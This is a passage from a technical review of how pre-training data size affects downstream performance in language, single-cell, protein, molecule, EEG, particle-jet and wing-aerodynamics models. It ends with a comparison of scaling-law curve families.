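| Falls to zero over the last quarter | 2 trillion | 62.2 | 33.7 | 38.4 |

With either schedule, the model trained on more data was better before fine-tuning and worse after it. Learning-rate decay cannot explain this result for the constant-rate runs, but the comparison is still far from clean. The longer runs used batches four times as large. They also had higher validation loss than the shorter runs despite better benchmark scores, so something else about the set-up may have changed. The drop on MMLU, where guessing scores 25, was also small at 1.4 points.

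*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* also reports signs that GPT-style models lost the ability to learn, even when the mix of training text stayed the same. As this happened, more of their internal units became nearly inactive and their weights grew larger. This is a different mechanism of harm from sharpness, and the same remedies might not work.

Any harm from longer pre-training probably depends on both the amount of data and the training recipe. The controlled runs are strong evidence that more pre-training data makes small models more fragile when they are trained with the usual optimizer and a decaying learning rate. The evidence that any particular number of tokens is harmful in itself is much weaker, because the point at which more data starts to hurt changes with the optimizer, the peak learning rate, the length of the decay and the size of the fine-tuning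 changes. None of these studies has measured a decline caused by longer pre-training in models of 7 billion parameters or more.

A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would train one model at a constant learning rate and branch off at several data sizes. Each size would have two branches, one with no learning-rate decay and one with a decay lasting the same number of tokens at every size. The batch size would stay fixed, and the fine-tuning learning rate would be tuned for each branch. If fine-tuned performance fell with more pre-training even without decay, that would suggest the extra data was responsible. If it fell only with decay, that would suggest the harm came from decaying a longer-trained model.

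## Do cell and protein models stop gaining from more data?

Biologists now pre-train models on cells and proteins much as others do on text. The first single-cell models learned from about 1 million cells, and newer collections hold more than 100 million. But DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, found that performance on later tasks levels off with a fraction of that data. Other researchers dispute the cause and, depending on their explanation, recommend building larger models, training for longer, or collecting cells from more places.

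### What single-cell models learn

A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies in each cell, which gives one number for each of about 20,000 genes. A single-cell foundation model pre-trains on millions of these expression profiles without needing labels, usually by predicting hidden parts of a profile from the rest.

Geneformer, a widely used model of this kind, turns each profile into a list of genes ranked by their expression relative to their typical levels across the whole collection (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*), so a gene that is highly active in almost every cell drops down the list. Training hides 15% of the genes in each cell, and the model predicts them from a vocabulary of 20,271.

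Researchers use the model's internal features to identify cell types, tell diseased cells from healthy ones, and predict what happens when a gene is switched off. Another common task is batch integration, which combines measurements from different laboratories so that cells group by type rather than by laboratory. As with language models, researchers either use the features directly (zero-shot) or fine-tune the model on labelled cells. Pre-training data size here means the number of cells.

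### Four hundred models on 22.2 million cells

DenAdel and colleagues drew their pre-training data from a corpus of 22.2 million human cells. They compared five architectures, including transformers and autoencoders, which compress a cell's gene expression profile into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. To vary diversity as well as size, they sampled the corpus in three ways: at random, with extra weight on rare cell types, and by geometric sketching, which chooses cells spread evenly over the range of expression profiles.

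DenAdel and colleagues pre-trained 400 models and ran 6,400 experiments on them, covering both zero-shot and fine-tuned tasks. Performance tended to plateau at dataset sizes well below those of current training collections, and the team found no clear scaling law for data. They advise developers to balance model capacity, data and computation instead of increasing all three.

The learning saturation point, used to locate the plateau, is the smallest dataset with which a model passes 95% of its best score. This measure is easy to compare across tasks, but a score that rises slowly and steadily can also pass the 95% threshold early. The scores in this table are invented.

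| Pre-training cells | Steady rise | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 million | 0.770 | 0.600 |
| 2.2 million | 0.785 | 0.795 |
| 22 million | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 95% of the best score | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Learning saturation point | 0.22 million | 2.2 million |

The first curve never slows down, yet its saturation point comes ten times earlier than that of the curve that does flatten. The saturation point mostly reflects the score with the smallest dataset. If simple methods already reach 0.77 on a test, almost any model will appear to saturate immediately.

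Extending the experiment to 220 million cells would distinguish the steady curve from the flat one. The steady curve would reach 0.815, and 95% of that is 0.774, so its saturation point would move to 2.2 million cells, while the flat curve's would stay where it was. Without a larger dataset, the shape of the whole curve is better evidence than the saturation point of whether a model has stopped gaining from more data.

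The corpus came from Fischer, Fischer and colleagues, who in *scTab* trained a model directly on labelled cells to predict their types. That model's performance did improve with both data and model size. The additional cells therefore contained useful information about cell types, but extracting it may require labels.

A plateau could also appear because the benchmarks are too easy. *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (2026) found that normalised expression counts capture many key aspects of cell identity without a pre-trained model. The position paper *Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability* notes that the leading models' reported accuracies now exceed 85–95% on standard cell-type benchmarks. It argues that scores this close to the ceiling cannot show which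 model is better. Such scores could not show the benefit of more data either.

A ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the models have plenty of room to improve on some tests. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* found that using Geneformer and scGPT to group cells by type worked less well than simply using the most variable genes. According to *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, zero-shot models rarely beat strong classical methods, but many did better than raw expression when only one labelled cell per type was available. Tests with very few labels are therefore a good place to look for gains from more pre-training data, as they were for images.

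### Geneformer with 1, 30 and 104 million cells

Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues say their earlier work on Geneformer showed consistent gains on downstream tasks from larger and more diverse pre-training data. For the new version, they collected about 104 million cells from 2,903 datasets, removed duplicated studies, and limited each tissue to no more than a quarter of the cells. The largest model, with 316 million parameters, did better zero-shot on four gene-classification tasks than other methods fully trained on those tasks.

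This comparison does not isolate the effect of data. The original Geneformer had 10 million parameters, was trained on about 30 million cells, and took up to 2,048 genes per cell as input. The new one is larger, was trained on more cells, and takes up to 4,096 genes. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues report a power law for parameters, and every model in that analysis was trained on only a tenth of the new collection.

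In one experiment, they did hold the amount of data fixed, pre-training models of about 40 million parameters on either the old collection or an equal number of tokens from the new, more varied one. The new data gave a lower pre-training loss. Variety is a plausible reason, but newer sequencing methods also detect more genes per cell, so better measurements may have contributed.

In *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics*, Chen, Schmidt and Henao (2026) reached a different conclusion using the old 30-million-cell collection. They trained the original Geneformer and a modified version that discourages the model from predicting the same gene twice in one cell. As they increased the data from 10,000 cells to 30 million, accuracy at predicting hidden genes rose, then levelled off at around 1 million. For both architectures, models trained on 1 million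 cells matched or beat those trained on 30 million. The smaller dataset also gave better zero-shot batch integration, and the modified model trained on it had the best average rank across the downstream tests.

The smaller dataset's better result is odd, since it was a random sample of the larger one. The batch size differed between the two (12 and 8), so the training set-up may partly explain it. The plateau is easier to reconcile with the Geneformer team's results. A random sample of a million cells from a varied collection keeps much of its variety, which Chen, Schmidt and Henao acknowledge may have favoured their smaller datasets. Going from 1 to 30 million cells in their experiment mostly added similar cells, while the 104-million-cell collection added new studies, tissues and diseases.

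### Would a larger model use the extra cells?

A plateau may come from the model's limited size, as the additive law predicts when only the data grows. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, make this objection to DenAdel and colleagues, who hardly varied model size. To test it, they varied the two quantities independently. Their model turns each cell into eight tokens and predicts the tokens of further cells of the same type. They trained 22 combinations of model size (1.3 to 84 million parameters) and data (38 to 362 million cells), and obtained

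loss = 2.90 + 20,500 / N^0.81 + 4,280 / D^0.57

Here D counts the cells seen in training, including any repeats. The formula predicted the loss to within 0.5% for four runs left out of the fit, including one with about a billion cells. This is good evidence that the pre-training loss of a single-cell model can follow an ordinary scaling law.

It is much weaker evidence that model size caused the plateau DenAdel and colleagues found. The next table applies the formula to the smallest and largest models. The first row is an extrapolation to about a tenth of the smallest data size tested.

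| Cells seen | Data term | Loss, 1.3 million parameters | Loss, 84 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 1.03 | 4.16 | 3.94 |
| 22 million | 0.28 | 3.41 | 3.19 |
| 362 million | 0.06 | 3.18 | 2.96 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

Sharipov and colleagues expect a plateau once the data term falls below the model-size term. For their smallest model, that happens at about 32 million cells, more than the whole corpus of 22.2 million, and larger models need even more cells to reach it. If the same law applied to the models of DenAdel and colleagues, the pre-training loss of those models should have kept falling up to the full corpus, with no plateau at a fraction of it. The law may well not apply, because the architectures differ and the models may have seen each cell many times.

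Chen, Schmidt and Henao also tried larger models on the full 30 million cells. Enlarging the smallest models helped most, and the gains then tapered off, so limited model capacity does not seem to explain their plateau either.

Pre-training loss could also keep improving while downstream performance does not. Sharipov and colleagues acknowledge this, since their law describes only pre-training loss. During each run, they also measured the loss on untreated cells from a benchmark for predicting how cells respond to gene changes. That loss fell sharply in the first few hundred steps, then rose for the rest of the run and ended higher than it began, while the loss on the main collection kept falling. This happened at every model and data size. They suspect a mismatch between the broad collection and the benchmark's narrow set of cell lines. They have not yet fine-tuned the models on the benchmark,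 so it is unclear whether performance on the benchmark's prediction task would suffer too.

### Training steps and repeated cells

The number of training steps can also determine whether a data curve looks flat. In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a 19-million-parameter model on 25,000 to 200,000 cells, always for 60,000 steps. The fitted curve was nearly flat, with an eightfold increase in cells changing the error by only about 0.5%. With a tenth of the cells held out for testing, the model passed through the smallest dataset about 85 times and the largest about 11 times, so Kendiukhov does not treat the result as a scaling law for data. The result does suggest that, with computation fixed, repeating a small sample worked almost as well as adding new cells.

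Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer test in *CellWorld*. Their models learn from spatial transcriptomics, which records each cell's position in a slice of tissue and the genes it expressed. The full dataset has 46 million human cells from 72 slides and 11 organs. They pre-trained a model with 37 million trainable parameters on all or part of this dataset, then used linear probes to predict each cell's type, its tissue region, and the mix of cell types around it. All three scores have a maximum of 1.

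| Share of cells | Slides | Organs | Steps | Cell type | Region | Surrounding cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 11 | 10,000 | 0.723 | 0.572 | 0.558 |
| 25% | 72 | 11 | 10,000 | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.559 |
| 5% | 64 | 11 | 10,000 | 0.720 | 0.565 | 0.551 |
| 25% | 72 | 11 | 2,500 | 0.725 | 0.542 | 0.532 |
| 5% | 64 | 11 | 500 | 0.720 | 0.531 | 0.514 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.724 | 0.563 | 0.549 |
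| 5% | 4 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.666 | 0.471 | 0.413 |

In the first three rows, where the number of training steps is fixed, using twenty times as many cells raises the region score by only 0.007. When the number of steps grows in proportion to the data, as in the fifth, fourth and first rows, the score rises from 0.531 to 0.572. Most of that gain comes from longer training, because a model trained on the small dataset for the full 10,000 steps scores nearly as high.

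At a fixed number of training steps, performance therefore does level off with more distinct cells. Cell-type scores hardly change in either comparison, which supports the suspicion that identifying cell types is too easy a test.

### Number of cells or variety of sources?

The last row of the table shows that the variety of slides matters. With the same number of cells and steps, taking the 5% sample from 4 slides instead of 64 lowered the region score from 0.565 to 0.471. Fine-tuning almost closed the gap for cell types (0.738 against 0.740) but not for regions (0.556 against 0.631). The 5% sample from 64 slides also slightly outperformed the 25% sample from 4 slides on both spatial tasks, although it had a fifth as many cells.

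Liu and colleagues conclude that cell count matters less than broad sources and enough training, but in their results it still seems to matter a good deal when there are few sources. Of the two four-slide samples, the one with five times as many cells had a region score of 0.563, compared with 0.471 for the other, even though it covered one organ fewer. The samples used different slides, and a lucky choice of slides could account for part of the difference. Repeating the experiment with other slides would help.

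Sharipov and colleagues cite similar evidence from Dibaeinia and colleagues, who studied how well a model recovers the effects of changing a gene. With the number of cells held equal, the model recovered an effect better when its training data included that change in more cell types. The number of cells was only weakly related to how well it did.

This is a good explanation for at least some of the single-cell plateaus. A random sample of a large collection leaves out many cells but few sources, so adding back the missing cells helps little. The reweighting and sketching that DenAdel and colleagues used can raise the share of rare cells, but they cannot add a tissue or disease that the corpus lacks. Their plateau is therefore stronger evidence about adding more cells from the same corpus than about adding new kinds of data.

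### An early plateau in protein models

Protein language models treat a protein as text, with the 20 common amino acids as its letters. In 2024, some researchers thought that these models had already stopped gaining from scale. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained models with 5 to 650 million parameters on 6.5 to 20.8 billion tokens, in a single pass through the data. The training loss settled near 2.4 whatever the size of the model or dataset. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about eleven equally likely amino acids.

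The experiment covered only a threefold range of data, which makes a slow power law hard to detect. The fitted formula was unusable because one of its constants for data size was negative. From another fit, Serrano and colleagues calculated that the best model for a compute budget of 10^17 operations would have about 50 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of training compute, that budget would be enough to train such a model on only about 330,000 tokens, or roughly a thousand proteins. The team did not test any downstream task, so the plateau gives little evidence about how useful the models were.

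### Predicting which mutations a protein tolerates

A common downstream task for these models is fitness prediction. Researchers make many mutants of a protein in the laboratory and measure how well each one works. A protein language model can rank the same mutants without using any of these measurements. It is trained on natural sequences, most of which evolution has kept because they work, so mutants to which it assigns a low probability are more likely to be faulty. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the measured one, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

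Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, used this task to look for saturation. They tested 14 models from the AMPLIFY family on 213 sets of mutants from the ProteinGym benchmark. Each model was trained on a different yearly version of the UniRef100 protein database, from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation improved over the period, but not steadily. It dropped between 2018 and 2021 although the database kept growing, and it was only 0.38 in the best year.

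Individual proteins differed widely from this average. Predictions tended to improve in later years for proteins with many known relatives in the databases, but the trend was weak or downward for those with few. Gains were most consistent when the laboratory test measured how well a whole organism grows or survives. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial protein, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6.

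Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, because performance still depends on which sequences each year adds or removes. The β-lactamase results support this for one protein, but the fluctuations in the average are ambiguous. AMPLIFY has only one training run for each year's data, so some of the fluctuations could be random. Performance could also fluctuate after the model had stopped improving on average. Several runs for each year would show how much of the variation comes from the data.

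The yearly versions also differ in redundancy. UniRef100 has grown faster than the versions of the database that group similar sequences, so new entries increasingly resemble old ones. As with cells, the amount of new material grows more slowly than the number of examples. Adding relatives of a common protein could improve predictions for that protein without helping with a rare one, which would fit the differences Spinner and colleagues found.

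Laboratory measurements improved predictions more than additional years of sequences did. Training a simple linear model on the protein models' features raised the correlation to 0.52 with 10% of the mutants in each set and to about 0.675 with 80%. These figures overstate performance because the random splits let different mutations at the same position appear in both training and test data. Under stricter splits, more measurements still helped, but a later pre-training year gave no consistent benefit.

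For β-lactamase, a linear model trained on a single experiment from 2012 predicted the results of later experiments with a correlation of about 0.6, whichever protein model supplied the features. Zero-shot predictions did not reach that level until the protein models were trained on data from around 2020. But the four β-lactamase experiments tested nearly the same mutations, so this comparison partly measures how well laboratories agree. It is weaker evidence about how one experiment would help predict the effects of unmeasured mutations.

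## What happens with molecules, brain recordings and particle physics?

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, so they can pre-train models on molecules much as biologists do on proteins. In the SMILES notation, ethanol is CCO. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pre-trained transformers on up to 42.4 billion tokens of SMILES, about a billion molecules. They hid 15% of the tokens and trained the models to predict them from the rest. They then tested the models on 36 downstream tasks from the MoleculeNet benchmark, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV, how well it dissolves in water, or one of 24 quantum-chemical properties.

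### More molecules, or longer training?

To measure the effect of data size, Sagawa and Kojima trained a model with 4.9 million parameters on five nested datasets of 0.7, 1.3, 2.7, 5.3 and 42.4 billion tokens, with four passes through each. The pre-training loss fell as the data grew. Downstream scores usually improved between 0.7 and 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion the gains shrank and some scores got worse.

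The early improvement probably has little to do with the number of molecules. Four passes through the full collection took 95,000 updates, so at the same batch size, four passes through the two smallest datasets would have taken only about 1,600 and 2,900. The learning rate rose over the first 5,000 updates, so both runs ended before it reached its full value. Sagawa and Kojima left these two runs out of their scaling-law fit because the loss had not converged.

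They also tested checkpoints from the run on the full collection, one for every quarter of a pass. Fine-tuned scores levelled off early, and linear-probe scores tended to fall. Performance peaked during the first pass, before the model had seen any molecule twice, so repetition cannot explain why it stopped improving. On 26 of the 36 tasks, linear-probe scores tended to fall as the pre-training loss fell.

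Two other explanations fit the results poorly. The model's loss at filling in hidden tokens fell on the test molecules as well, which suggests they weren't too different from the pre-training molecules. The total curvature of the loss also fell as pre-training continued, whereas an explanation based on sharpness, a suspected cause of catastrophic overtraining, would require it to rise.

Limited model size could still be a cause. Larger models mostly did better on both kinds of test. On the HIV task, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100, the fine-tuned score rose from 79.2 with 4.9 million parameters to 84.0 with 204 million. But Sagawa and Kojima used only the 4.9-million-parameter model to measure how data size affects downstream performance.

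### Why a linear probe can fall while fine-tuning holds steady

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the model's features. Suppose a molecule is toxic if it contains exactly one of two chemical groups. An early checkpoint might have a feature that is high for exactly those molecules, and a probe could read toxicity straight from it. A later checkpoint might instead have a separate feature for each group, which is more useful for filling in hidden atoms. No weighted sum of those two features can separate the toxic molecules from the rest.

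The later model still contains everything needed to predict toxicity, and fine-tuning can rebuild the missing combination. If the probe score falls while the fine-tuned score holds steady, that suggests the information is still there but harder to read. It doesn't prove this, because fine-tuning can also relearn a lost feature from the labelled examples.

### Brain recordings and the size of the encoder

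Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes ten EEG encoders with 5.8 million to 2 billion parameters, trained to fill in hidden stretches of recordings. The team tested them on 23 tasks, including recognising sleep stages, emotions and imagined movements. They averaged accuracy over the classes in each task, then over the tasks.

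The largest collection held 79,910 hours of recordings. The smallest encoder did best with 20% of it, about 16,000 hours, scoring 56.35% after fine-tuning. With the full collection, its fine-tuned score fell to 55.34% and its linear-probe score fell from 53.09% to 51.71%. The next table gives the fine-tuned scores for a second collection.

| Share of the collection | Approximate hours | 5.8 million parameters | 46.3 million parameters |
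|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,963 | 54.54% | 54.98% |
| 20% | 9,926 | 53.40% | 55.26% |
| 50% | 24,814 | 56.00% | 57.15% |
| 100% | 49,628 | 54.74% | 57.07% |

The smaller encoder declined between 50% and 100% of the data, while the larger one stayed almost flat. The team suggests that an encoder of a given size can use only so much data, and that larger encoders saturate later. They fitted

score = A + B · 2u / (1 + u²), with u = H / H*

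where H is the number of hours and H* is the number at which the score peaks. The fit puts H* at about 22,000 hours for the smaller encoder and 40,000 for the larger, so eight times the parameters would make only 1.8 times as much data useful.

This curve has a peak whenever B is positive, so a good fit is weak evidence that a peak exists. The fit also uses six constants for twelve scores, gives the awkward 53.40% score a quarter of the normal weight, and restricts the larger encoder's peak to between 24,814 and 49,628 hours. Other curve shapes put the smaller encoder's peak anywhere from about 17,000 to 32,000 hours. When the team left out each score in turn and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was 0.71 points, against 1.08 for a flat line, which is modest support for the shape of the curve. But the three runs behind each score repeat only the fine-tuning, and the smaller encoder's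 scores go down, up and down again, so a one-point fall could easily be chance.

The number of updates is a more serious problem because every run made 50 passes through its data, so training on the full collection took ten times as many updates as training on the 10% sample. Longer training can lower scores even when the data stays the same. With the full second collection, the larger encoder's score dropped from 59.05% at epoch 29 to 57.07% at epoch 49, even though its pre-training loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079.

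The flat stretch in the table therefore depends on when training stopped. By epoch 29, the run on the full collection had made only about 1.2 times as many updates as the complete run on half of it, yet it scored 1.9 points higher, so the extra recordings may have helped. But this comparison favors the full collection, because the team picked that checkpoint for its high score.

Variety in the data seems to matter here, as it did for cells. The smaller encoder scored higher after fine-tuning when it was pre-trained on a tenth of the second collection, which draws on 521 datasets, than when it was pre-trained on 25,067 hours from nine datasets (54.54% against 52.91%). The team also prepared the recordings differently in the two collections, which may account for some of the gap.

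Linear-probe and fine-tuned scores also diverged in this study, but not always in the same direction as for molecules. As the pre-training data grew from 50% to 100% of the second collection, the larger encoder's probe score improved while its fine-tuned score stayed flat. Probe scores also depend on how the probe combines the features. Keeping the features from different electrodes and moments separate, instead of averaging them, raised the mean score across 26 models from 44.7% to 49.6%. Sagawa and Kojima averaged the features over a molecule's tokens, so some of the decline in their probe scores may come from the averaging.

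### Particle jets with many labels and with few

High-energy particle collisions produce quarks and gluons, which turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists can simulate jets in huge numbers and know what produced each one. In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on simulated jets and fine-tuned them to identify jets from top quarks. They compared seven pre-training objectives: classifying jets, generating them, filling in hidden particles, and every combination of the three. They varied the pre-training data from 100,000 to 100 million jets, but only for their smallest model, with about 100,000 parameters.

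Their main score is background rejection. They set the classifier's threshold to keep 30% of the top-quark jets, then count how many ordinary jets it rejects for each one it lets through. A score of 1,000 means about one ordinary jet in 1,000 gets through.

| Pre-training objective | Labelled jets | No pre-training | 100,000 jets | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
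| Classification | 10,000 | 75 | 602 | 653 | 796 | 331 |
| Hidden particles | 10,000 | 75 | 287 | 406 | 487 | 539 |
| Both | 10,000 | 75 | 603 | 450 | 269 | 675 |
| Classification | 1.2 million | 1,528 | 1,457 | 1,894 | 2,396 | 2,731 |
| Hidden particles | 1.2 million | 1,528 | 1,335 | 1,350 | 1,644 | 1,793 |
| Both | 1.2 million | 1,528 | 1,365 | 1,761 | 1,963 | 2,006 |

For each objective, Elsharkawy and colleagues fitted a straight line:

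rejection = a + m · log₁₀(pre-training jets)

The slope m is the gain from ten times as much pre-training data. With 1.2 million labelled jets, it was positive for all seven objectives and averaged 182.5. With 10,000, it averaged 1.4 because large positive and negative slopes cancelled out, such as about +84 for filling in hidden particles and −67 for classification. A straight line also fit most of the low-label results poorly.

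Compared with no pre-training, pre-training still helps most when labels are few, as it did for language and images, even though the results above seem to suggest otherwise. With 10,000 labelled jets, pre-training a classifier on 100,000 jets raised rejection from 75 to 602. With 1.2 million labelled jets, the same pre-training lowered it slightly, from 1,528 to 1,457.

The slopes measure the gain from pre-training on more jets instead of fewer, and this gain was larger when labels were plentiful. Liew and Kato found the opposite in language models, where a longer second stage reduced the benefit of further pre-training. The jet result also conflicts with the multiplicative law, which predicts the same percentage cut in error however many labels there are. The fine-tuned models' loss shows the same contrast, so the choice of score doesn't explain it.

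One possible explanation is that a small pre-training set already teaches the broad features that a model can use with 10,000 labels, while finer features need more labels before they help. The drop from 796 to 331 may have a different cause, such as a very small model becoming too specialised in the ten jet types it learned to classify. Larger models scored higher after classification pre-training on all 100 million jets. With 10,000 labels, a model with 7 million parameters reached 850 and one with 51 million reached 1,121. Elsharkawy and colleagues say the low-label result needs to be confirmed in larger models.

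The training procedure could also have affected the results. The team stopped pre-training when the validation loss levelled off or rose, or when fine-tuned performance stopped improving, so the number of updates and the number of passes over the data both varied as the dataset grew. They chose the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each model size, but not for each number of labels.

More pre-training was not always better with plentiful labels either. In the 51-million-parameter classifier, the loss after fine-tuning was lowest at about 88,000 to 100,000 pre-training steps, while the pre-training loss kept improving until about 161,000. The difference was small (0.1411 against 0.1422), and the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once.

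For a second downstream task, generating new jets, the pre-training objective mattered most. In the two larger models, pre-training improved most measures of the jets' internal structure only when it included generation. All the objectives used the same simulated jets, so well-matched data is not enough if the pre-training objective doesn't suit the downstream task.

### Aircraft wings, where more data kept helping

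Wing designers need to know the pressure and friction across a wing's surface, but simulating the airflow takes a long time. In *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a transformer to predict these quantities from a wing's shape and flight conditions. Their pre-training dataset contains 28,856 simulated flows around 4,239 simplified wings. They then fine-tuned the model on about 450 flows around variants of a NASA research wing, whose shapes are more detailed and partly outside the range of the pre-training wings.

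After fine-tuning on 450 flows, the pre-trained model had an average error of 0.36%, about 84% lower than that of a model trained from scratch on the same flows. Even without fine-tuning, its error was about 64% lower than the from-scratch model's.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of data size by pre-training on 50%, 75% and 90% of the collection. Each increase reduced error on new simplified wings, though by less each time. More pre-training data also reduced error on the NASA variants after fine-tuning. Within the range tested, data size affected error on the NASA variants more than model size did.

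Every run had 585,600 updates, so longer training cannot explain the improvement. But with 64 flows per update, the model went through the smallest set about 2,600 times and the largest about 1,400 times. The extra repetition may have hurt performance with the smaller sets and so exaggerated the improvement.

The range is also less than twofold, which is too narrow to rule out a plateau further on. It was sixtyfold for molecules and a thousandfold for jets. Pre-training and fine-tuning are also unusually similar here because both teach the model to predict the same physical quantities, whereas the chemical and EEG models were pre-trained to fill in hidden pieces and then fine-tuned to predict something else.

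### What the plateaus share

The next table compares the conditions under which downstream performance levelled off or fell as the pre-training data grew.

| Data | Model parameters | Updates as data grew | Learning rate after warm-up | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 4.9 million | Grew in proportion | Constant | 641 to 133,885 per dataset |
| EEG | 5.8 and 46.3 million | Grew in proportion | Fell along a cosine curve | At most 40 per person and class |
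| Jets | 0.1 million | Depended on a stopping rule | Fell along a cosine curve | 10,000 |

All three plateaus appeared in fairly small models, and larger models generally did better after fine-tuning in all three fields. None of these studies held the number of updates fixed, and none reports repeating pre-training at the same data size to measure how much scores vary by chance. The wing study held the number of updates fixed and found no plateau, but Liu and colleagues' cell models levelled off even with a fixed number of updates. Uncontrolled training length is therefore a plausible cause of some plateaus, but not all.

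A shortage of labels cannot be the common cause either. The jet plateau disappeared with 1.2 million labels, but performance on the quantum-chemical tasks levelled off even though many of them have more than 100,000 labelled molecules. With the wings, more pre-training data helped despite there being only about 450 fine-tuning examples.

The pre-training objective doesn't distinguish the cases any better. Among the jet models with few labels, filling in hidden particles was the only objective for which every increase in pre-training data helped. The chemical and EEG models also learned by filling in hidden pieces, so it's hard to blame their declines on that objective being too remote from the downstream tasks. Learning-rate decay, another suspected cause of catastrophic overtraining, could have contributed to the declines in the EEG and jet models, but the chemical models' linear-probe scores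 fell at a constant learning rate.

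## Which curve should be fitted, and how far can it be trusted?

The jet study fitted a straight line in the logarithm of the data size, the EEG study fitted a curve with a built-in peak, and many of the earlier studies fitted a power law with a floor. The choice matters because formulas that fit the measured range almost equally well can give very different predictions for larger amounts of data. *(Mis)Fitting* found that only 28 of 51 scaling-law papers describe how they fitted their curves, and that researchers have no consensus on how far beyond the data a law stays accurate.

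### Six families of curve

A power law with a floor leaves out the early stage, when a model trained on little data does no better than guessing. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, proposed a formula that also covers this stage. The table compares it with the other common families of curves, where x is the amount of pre-training data, y is the error, and y₀ is the error from guessing.

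| Family | Formula | Shapes it can represent | Shapes it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | y = B · x^−β | The same percentage fall with every tenfold increase | A slow start, a plateau, a rise |
| Power law with a floor | y = E + B · x^−β | A fall that levels off | A slow start, a rise |
| Shifted power law | y = B · (1/x + γ)^β | A fall that levels off, at B · γ^β | A slow start, a rise |
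| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | (y − E) / (y₀ − y)^α = B · x^−β | A slow start, then a fall that levels off | A rise |
| Log law | y = A − B · log x | The same absolute fall with every tenfold increase | A slow start, a plateau, a rise |
| Broken power law | Given below | All of these, as well as rises and repeated turns | No smooth shape, given enough breaks |

The first five are monotonic, so they never change direction. A developer who fits one of them assumes that more data will not raise the error, so a good fit to the early part of a curve is no evidence against a later rise. Some families also have variants. The log law for translation scores has an extra exponent, and Gokce and colleagues added their shift to x itself, which makes the curve start flat on logarithmic axes.

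To derive their formula, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues treated the error as a weighted average of y₀ and E, with weights B · x^−β and 1. The first weight is large when there is little data, which keeps the error near y₀, and it shrinks toward zero as data grows, so the error approaches E. Rearranging the average gives the formula in the table with α = 1. They let α vary because α = 0 gives the power law with a floor.

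### The broken power law

Caballero and colleagues joined several power laws smoothly end to end, as astronomers already did for some physical data. With one break, the formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* is

y = a + b · x^−c₀ · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ · f₁)

and every further break multiplies the second term by another bracket of the same kind. The constants are:

- a, the limit that y approaches if the last segment falls
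- b, the height of the first segment
- c₀, the exponent of the first segment
- d₁, the amount of data at which the first break occurs
- c₁, the change in the exponent at that break
- f₁, the width of the break, with small values giving a sharp turn

When x is far below d₁, the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above d₁, the bracket raised to its exponent is about (x/d₁)^−c₁, so the curve's exponent changes from c₀ to c₀ + c₁. If that sum is negative, the error rises. A curve with one break has six constants, and each further break adds three. With enough breaks the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a close fit alone means little. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the few points with the largest x from the data available for fitting, then using the number of breaks whose fitted curve predicts them best.

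"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" tests the broken power law on a benchmark from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which has 72 curves for image classification with 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class and 20 curves for language tasks. The broken power law best predicted the held-out larger sizes on 50 of the 72 image curves (69%). The form proposed by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came second, with 10. Ten of the language curves measure downstream tasks, and the broken power law was best on seven of those.

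The benchmark is a mild test of extrapolation, because Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted each image curve up to half of the largest data size and so predicted at most twice as far as the fitted data. For the image curves, they also stopped counting examples once accuracy had peaked, because accuracy fell when they trained for too long on a subset of 12 million images. The benchmark therefore leaves out the downturns that only a broken power law can represent.

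*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the formulas again on more data. The next table shows the typical prediction error, roughly in percent. Double descent is a pattern in which error falls, rises and then falls again.

| Method | 72 image curves | 192 language-model curves | 16 double-descent curves |
|---|---|---|---|
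| Pure power law | 10.46 | 7.32 | 11.40 |
| Power law with a floor | 8.23 | 5.45 | 11.40 |
| Shifted power law | 6.15 | 8.37 | 13.33 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | 4.15 | 4.10 | 9.10 |
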